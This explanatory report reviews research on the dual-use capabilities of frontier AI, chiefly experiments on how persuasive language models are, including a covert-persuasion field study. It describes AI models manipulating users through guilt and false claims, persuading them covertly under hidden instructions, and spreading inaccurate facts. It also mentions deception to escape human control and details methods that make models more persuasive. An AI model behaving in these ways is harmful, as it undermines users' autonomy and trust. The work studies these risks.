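# Dual-use capabilities of frontier AI in persuasion, psychological influence, finance and biology, and the case for oversight

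## What does it mean to call an AI capability dual-use?

A dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, so it is hard to remove the harm without losing the benefit. Researchers and governments now apply the term to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Most are language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can hold conversations, write programs and carry out tasks for a user. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the example of a system that can talk people into quitting smoking but could also talk them into a scam or a cult.

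Four channels of possible harm recur in the debate over how closely to oversee such models. Persuasion by a model could change what many people believe or do, such as how they vote. Psychological influence may harm the judgement or feelings of a model's own users over long conversations. Financial manipulation covers trading systems that distort prices and people who use models to run investment frauds or spread false market news. Biological assistance is help with laboratory science, which can speed up the search for a drug or bring someone closer to causing disease.

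### The term before AI

Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, trace concern about dual use to the 1950s, when nuclear research was expected to lead to both electricity and bombs, and then to the 1970s, when advances in biotechnology raised fears of biological weapons. The phrase seems to be newer. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found no use earlier than 1993, when it appeared in a passage on weapons of mass destruction written as if readers already knew the idea.

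In export control, the term has a fairly narrow meaning. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Dual use export controls*, EU law applies it to items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The controlled items include nuclear materials, lasers and avionics, and exporters seeking permission must tell the authorities who will receive an item and how it will be used. The US definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, covers items that have civil applications but can also be used for terrorism, military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

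This system did not work well for software. After the Second World War the United States treated encryption as a mainly military product and restricted trade in it, but civilian demand grew with the internet, and in the 1990s the government exempted mass-market products. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement between states to coordinate export controls, added intrusion software (tools that get past a computer's defences) to its control list. According to Riebe and colleagues, security companies objected because vague definitions could also cover the tools that defenders need.

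Biologists met a related problem, since the worry in their field was often about knowledge rather than goods. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* recounts how an influential US report of 2004 moved the concern from technologies to research itself. A US advisory board then defined "dual-use research of concern" as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat", as quoted in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*. Requiring direct misuse sets a fairly high bar, because almost any finding could contribute to harm indirectly. The US policy that carried the label lasted until July 2026, when the White House replaced it with one that bars federal money for the riskiest experiments, as ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk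 Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. The new policy also sets up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The term "dual-use" has at least two meanings, and the choice between them affects which AI capabilities count. The philosopher John Forge calls knowledge or an object dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to make or improvise a weapon. The World Health Organization applies the term more broadly, to research that should bring a clear benefit but could easily do harm instead. An AI's ability to help with biology can meet either definition, but its ability to persuade meets only the broader one. Some scholars doubt that information technology belongs in the category at all, since it is general-purpose and does not injure anyone directly.

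The drawback of the broader meaning is that it covers a great deal. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that "dual-use" describes a technology's possible applications and cannot settle whether a given use is acceptable. That seems right for AI too. Calling a capability dual-use identifies a problem, but the case for any particular restriction has to rest on evidence about how likely and how serious the harm is.

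### Two statements from 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities for which developers should test their models. One is "persuasion and manipulation", which covers skill at shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, promoting narratives, and getting people to do things they would not otherwise do. Deception is listed separately, help with biological weapons falls under "weapons acquisition", and market manipulation is not listed. The paper focuses on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it also counts a significant erosion of public discourse.

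In October of that year President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to learn from broad data, work across many contexts and contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Three examples followed:

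- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition's examples do not include persuasion. They mention deception only as a way for a model to evade its overseers, which would not cover a model that deceives savers on a fraudster's behalf. Because the words "such as" leave the list open, an official could have argued that a model with a strong ability to manipulate markets threatened economic security. Biological assistance is on the list, so it needed no such argument. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

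President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A new order in June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", based only on cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this category with the dual-use goods of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Some researchers have kept the wider list. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that tests recent models, treats persuasion and manipulation as a frontier risk.

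### Where the harm begins

Suppose a savings app offers a chatbot that runs on a frontier model. A customer has $1,000 to divide between a steady fund and a risky fund that might grow faster, and ends up with too much in the risky one. This could happen in quite different ways.

A malicious user may be responsible for the harm. For example, a fraudster who owns a stake in the risky fund could set up a copy of the chatbot and instruct it to talk savers into buying. The harm could also come from the model's own behaviour. If training rewarded replies that customers acted on, the model might have learned to exaggerate the fund's prospects even though nobody asked it to pressure customers. Or the product's design may be at fault, if its designers make the risky fund the default because the company earns higher fees on it.

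Shevlane and colleagues focus on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which a model uses its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. They leave aside harms that depend heavily on wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, pay more attention to design and describe developers and interface designers as "choice architects" who can steer people without removing any of their options.

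These causes need different remedies. A developer can ban the fraudster's account or retrain the model, but neither step changes a company's choice of default. Real cases may well involve more than one cause. If the company tells the chatbot to maximise purchases of the risky fund and the model makes customers feel guilty to get them to buy, both the instruction and the model's behaviour contribute to the harm.

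### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, including rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this scheme and separates manipulation from coercion and nudging. The table applies these terms to the savings chatbot.

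| Form of influence | How it works | What the savings chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence | Shows both funds' returns and worst years, and argues that someone who can wait 20 years can accept the swings |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken the person's reasoning | Suggests that a parent who picks the steady fund is letting the children down |
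| Deception (a special case of manipulation) | Deliberately causes a false belief | States that the risky fund has never had a losing year, when it has had several |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's choices, for instance by a threat | Threatens to lock the account until the money moves |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear and leaves them all open | Puts the risky fund first and selects it in advance |

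El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by AI output in terms of its likely effect on a person's decision-making. A researcher can therefore classify a chatbot's message without first deciding whether a machine can have intentions.

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. Persuasion that stirs emotion can still be rational, since feelings can properly inform a decision. A true warning that the risky fund once lost half its value may frighten a customer, but that fear is a reasonable response. Accurate information can also fail to count as rational persuasion, as when the chatbot overwhelms a novice with technical terms and so gives them no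 reasons they can weigh.

Nudging is also hard to classify. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish it from manipulation, while the 2024 scheme lists defaults and framing among the mechanisms of persuasion and classifies some uses of them as manipulative. A default that the customer can see and change with one tap looks like an ordinary nudge. If the same screen distracts the customer from the risky fund's fees, it is much closer to manipulation.

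These distinctions matter because influence can do harm in two ways. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide freely. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or action, such as a financial loss. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion does not, but either can cause outcome harm. An honest case for the risky fund may persuade a customer who, unknown to the chatbot, needs the money for tuition next year. A guilt-laden message may push another customer into the steady fund just before a crash, leaving them better off financially despite the manipulation.

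Someone who cares only about outcomes would not object to the lucky case. The scheme rests on the philosophical view that manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. Looking at the process is also practical, because a developer can examine a model's messages before release, when no customer has yet gained or lost anything.

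### Capability, propensity and effect

A finding that a model "can manipulate people" may refer to several things. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries to bring the ability out, for example by ordering the savings chatbot to sell the risky fund by any means. Propensity is how often the model attempts a behaviour, whether or not it works. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. If 12 of the chatbot's 400 replies contain a cue, its propensity is 3%.

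Efficacy is how much an attempt changes beliefs or actions compared with a control group of similar people who did not receive it. Without that comparison, a researcher cannot tell the chatbot's influence from what customers would have done after reading a leaflet. Even then, a change of mind doesn't prove manipulation, because good arguments change minds too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation" together, so its success rates don't distinguish sound argument from trickery. Akbulut and colleagues measured the cues and the changes in belief separately, and found that how often the cues appeared did not consistently predict success.

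Persuading customers in an experiment does not establish that a chatbot would have the same effect in the real world. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, and they read what the chatbot writes. Outside the experiment, a customer may never open the app, may ask a sister for advice, or may change the allocation back a week later. Simon considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the harder one.

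### How studies report the size of an effect

Suppose 100 customers read a leaflet and another 100 talk to the chatbot. Thirty of the leaflet readers choose the risky fund, and 40 of the chatbot users do. The effect is 10 percentage points, the difference between 40% and 30%. A headline writer could also call it a 33% increase, since 40 is a third more than 30.

In attitude studies, people often place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, and the results are reported as an average change in points, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of the participants moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

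To express an effect in standard deviations, researchers divide the change by the usual spread of the outcome among people, which lets them compare studies that use different scales. If leaflet readers put an average of $400 into the risky fund and chatbot users $450, and the standard deviation is $200, the effect is $50 divided by $200, or 0.25 standard deviations. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user invests more in the risky fund than about 60% of leaflet readers. The same $50 difference would be an effect of 0.5 if people varied less and the standard deviation were $100.

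The odds of an event are the number of people for whom it happens divided by the number for whom it does not. The odds of choosing the risky fund are 30 to 70, or about 0.43, among the leaflet readers and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, among the chatbot users. Dividing 0.67 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 1.56. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Chatbot users are 33% more likely to choose the fund, not 56%. The practical meaning of an odds ratio also depends on the starting rate. If only 1% of leaflet readers chose the risky fund, the same ratio would mean that about 1.5% of chatbot users did, a rise of half a percentage point.

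## How persuasive are frontier models in conversation, and why?

Until mid-2025, experiments suggested that language models persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, too small to distinguish from zero.

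Later experiments have found models more persuasive than people, and much of the change probably comes from what the pooled studies compared. Seven of their 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. A person writing a single message can take their time and write as much as the model does, but in a live conversation a model can send several hundred words in under a second.

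Hölbling and colleagues found that models performed relatively better in conversation once the analysis accounted for the model and the topic. This is weak evidence, because the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. One of the pooled studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had already found that a model was more persuasive than laypeople with a financial incentive to persuade.

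### The UK experiments of 2025

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, provides the most detailed evidence on what makes a model persuasive. It reports three UK experiments in which 19 models argued for stances on 707 political issues. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The models ranged from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were at the frontier in May 2025 but are well behind it now.

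Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinion by about 9 points.

The participants were paid crowd-workers, and the researchers chose the issue and the side the model would argue. People could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes, which suggests that they found the conversations fairly engaging. Still, outside a study, a chatbot would have to get people's attention without payment.

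A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 3.6 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved it by 6.9 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found instead that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Its studies were smaller, so they may have missed a difference of this size.

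### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the models and their instructions. The table gives the main results in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Effect without the change | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted from the trend) |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
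| A reward model that picks each reply, for open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 8.6 | 3.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from its main body of text. Size and persuasiveness had no clear relationship among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which used roughly five and 12 times as much computation, respectively, according to outside estimates.

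The most striking comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be equal in size. The newer version's gain in persuasiveness was larger than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Only OpenAI knows what it changed. A developer might therefore make a model considerably more persuasive through an update meant for something else, and find out only by testing.

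Tailoring arguments to each person, or "microtargeting", helped much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age, ideology and party. No method of using this information added more than a point. Arguments that work on one person seem to mostly work on others too.

### How a reward model picks the reply

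The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

Their more successful method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It worked in three steps:

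1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, so that it could predict from a conversation in progress how persuasive the outcome would be.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies.
3. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This process does not train the persuading model. The model writes many drafts, and a good judge discards the weak ones. This only helps if the drafts differ, which may be why commercial models gained so little. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that those models' replies are more consistent.

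Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model built with a tiny fraction of the computation used for GPT-4o, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The increase, about half, is close to the 51% they report as the largest boost from post-training. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards of commercial models. This possibility complicates any regulation based on model size.

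However, the small model relied on a judge that was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people. A fraudster copying the method would need substitutes for both the model and the conversations. This obstacle may be shrinking, since open models have improved greatly since 2025.

### Why facts persuade, and why accuracy fell

Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. The researchers tried eight, including a bare request to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than the bare request. Two techniques with a good record among human campaigners did worse than the bare request: moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before any argument. People may find such techniques less convincing when a machine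 uses them.

To find out why facts helped, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The reward model also increased the number of claims in the cases where it increased persuasion.

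This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the pattern can't come from more open-minded participants happening to hear more facts. But an instruction to use evidence might also change a model's tone or the structure of its arguments. The estimate is also imprecise. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99.

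The claims were often wrong. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. The share was lower where persuasion was higher:

- The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims under the information instruction and 78% under the others.
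- That version of GPT-4o also had an accuracy rate about 13 percentage points lower than the older, less persuasive version.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that models are more persuasive when they invent false claims to suit their case. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

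*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which led the research, offers another explanation. A model that tries to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material, so false claims would be a by-product of volume. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may be avoidable, since supervised fine-tuning made the open models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

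The researchers estimated what a determined persuader could achieve by using a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of features should have been most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI models made about 22 claims in each conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. A campaign that aimed only to persuade could therefore spread a lot of false information without intending to.

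### Voters who already had a candidate

People may not have had firm views on many of the 707 issues, so presidential candidates are a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The chatbot was instructed to be respectful and to rely on facts.

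The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* puts the larger shift at four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, calls the US result "not a huge effect" in Scientific American. Both descriptions are fair because political advertisements have so little effect on voters. Chatbots also shifted voters' preferences in the experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

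Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the shifts did not depend on hiding that aim. Accuracy was a problem here too. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If a model has better information about one side, asking it to be honest will not make its arguments equally reliable for both.

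### Contests with human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can be more persuasive than a person who is good at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructing them to argue with information. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

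The human persuaders in the first experiment came from three groups. The laypeople were ordinary crowd-workers. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd-workers who had competed over four rounds to change people's minds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. They and the tournament winners could also earn bonuses for persuading well, with a top prize of £1,000.

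A third experiment included professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion and how far ahead the AI was.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
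| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill helps, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as the laypeople. But the AI's effect was still more than 1.5 times the debaters' effect. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Across the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

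The setting favoured the AI in some ways. Everyone had to communicate by text, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that no one could use an AI's words, which also stopped the humans from pasting prepared answers. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. The experiments therefore provide evidence about text conversations between strangers, still a large category that includes campaign messages, online arguments and many scams.

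### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They first gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

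The debaters adopted some of the AI's habits. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, which amounted to fewer than two extra claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which was within the range of chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

In the first experiment, debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write it, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. With these restrictions, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

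This experiment is the best evidence so far on why the AI is more persuasive, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly instead of looking for patterns across different instructions. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

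Without its speed advantage and under the same constraints as a person, the AI did as well as some of the world's best debaters after they had studied its methods.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims, because the researchers cut length and speed together. The restricted AI sent fewer words as well as fewer claims, and gave people more time to think of objections. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. If claims do matter, they could work in different ways. Each one might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing what is on it.

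If that is what happens, the claims work less like rational persuasion and more like the jargon that overwhelms a novice saver. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. They were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Some models were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate, so a listener's protection from false claims depends heavily on the developer's choices.

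### Arguing back less

The listener's behaviour may also contribute. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments with S. Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's stated preference.

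People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that trying to change an AI's position is pointless because it is fixed. A person who doesn't defend their own view may be more open to the opposing one.

This effect is separate from the AI's ability to produce facts, because the replies came from the same source in both groups. It is unlikely to explain all of the AI's lead over the debaters, since nobody in those experiments knew what they were talking to. Some may have guessed, though. Participants rated the restricted AI as more human-like than the fast one, so it could have been less persuasive partly because people argued back more.

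Given this finding, telling people when they are talking to an AI could make those who continue the conversation easier to persuade, even though disclosure is commonly proposed as a way to protect them. Disclosure has other benefits, such as helping people decide whether to continue at all.

### From opinions to donations

A change of opinion matters more if it changes what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that led to action, and information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting action.

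In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, a kind of information that had worked well in the earlier research on political action.

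People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average than a control group who had an unrelated chat, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI was roughly three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of nearly 15p between the AI and the canvassers is more certain.

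The stakes were tiny, since participants could give at most the pound they had just earned by taking part, and people may be freer with such money than with their savings. A single gift of a few pence is also unlike a monthly direct debit, a commitment that someone may reconsider the next day. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends to a real choice with a small cost, but it is unknown whether it extends to a vote or a large investment.

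### How long the effects lasted

In the UK experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted the participants in their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people rated the same issues again.

The AI's effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

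A 2-point shift lasting most of a year is notable after a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and its persistence makes it less likely that people simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the initial effect had faded by then. A campaign that reached voters a few days before an election might benefit from nearly all of the initial effect, while one seeking lasting change would probably have to talk to people repeatedly. No one has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them.

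Repetition would also require people to keep coming back without being paid. This difficulty is relevant to the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

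## Does their persuasiveness carry over from experiments to ordinary life?

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had picked. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot and wanted to change minds would instead have to wait for the subject to come up, or force it into conversations about something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested the first approach under fairly realistic conditions.

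### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 active users entered the main experiment in August 2026. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

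The researchers divided these people at random into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

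The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted, as when someone asked about jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because the chatbot could bring it up in response to many everyday questions, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

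Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

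The covert effect is small, plausibly between zero and 0.069 standard deviations, and the 1-point shift in the vote could easily be chance. Surveys in each of the first seven weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign of a gradual build-up.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Many people in the covert group never saw the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end, but the subject still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

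The 0.034 effect is an average over the whole covert group, including the 40% who never encountered the topic. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057. An open conversation was still more than six times as effective.

Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation but count people as exposed only if the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives about 0.068 per person exposed. On either calculation, low exposure explains at most a twofold difference, which is much smaller than the tenfold gap.

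| Form of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert, averaged over everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| Covert, per person who met the topic | 0.057 |
| Covert, per person who met an argument for the assigned side | 0.068 |
| The same, among people whose conversations offered an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert, when researchers paid people to discuss the topic (a pilot on social media) | 0.17 |
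| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Some of the remaining gap probably exists because the covert conversations spent fewer words on basic income. The sentences that named it totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. Fifty-four words leave little room for the long runs of facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

Timing also affects the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have met the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening within a day of that survey, the covert effect per person reached was 0.14. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people's own choice of topics determined who was in it. In the UK experiments of 2025, about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's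 effect faded at the same rate here, it would drop to roughly 0.14, about twice the overall covert effect per person reached. Nobody knows whether it did, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the covert effect was.

Secrecy does not seem to be the main obstacle, since a chatbot that hides its aim can change minds to some extent once people are talking about the right subject. In the July pilot, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and the effect was undetectable after nine.

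More frequent mentions did not increase persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to estimate how many openings each person would offer. The third expected to offer the most openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third expected to offer the fewest, but showed no larger shift. This is weak evidence against the idea that the effect builds with repetition, because even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks.

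### The risk of getting caught

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the service was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because gentle persuasion has little effect and a chatbot that raised politics more often or argued harder would be easier to notice. Outside auditors could also ask a chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its answers.

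In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. The episode shows that a chatbot can present users with political claims they didn't ask for, but it isn't evidence that users believed them. The insertions were so blatant that they quickly became a news story.

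The field experiment covers only attitudes to basic income, and its results could overstate or understate persuasiveness in ordinary life. Attitudes to abortion or a presidential candidate would probably be harder to change. The payments kept people talking, and the added features steered some of them towards economics. On the other hand, the consent form told participants that they might meet persuasive material. They had also used the service for only a month before the persuasion began, while people may have trusted a commercial chatbot for years.

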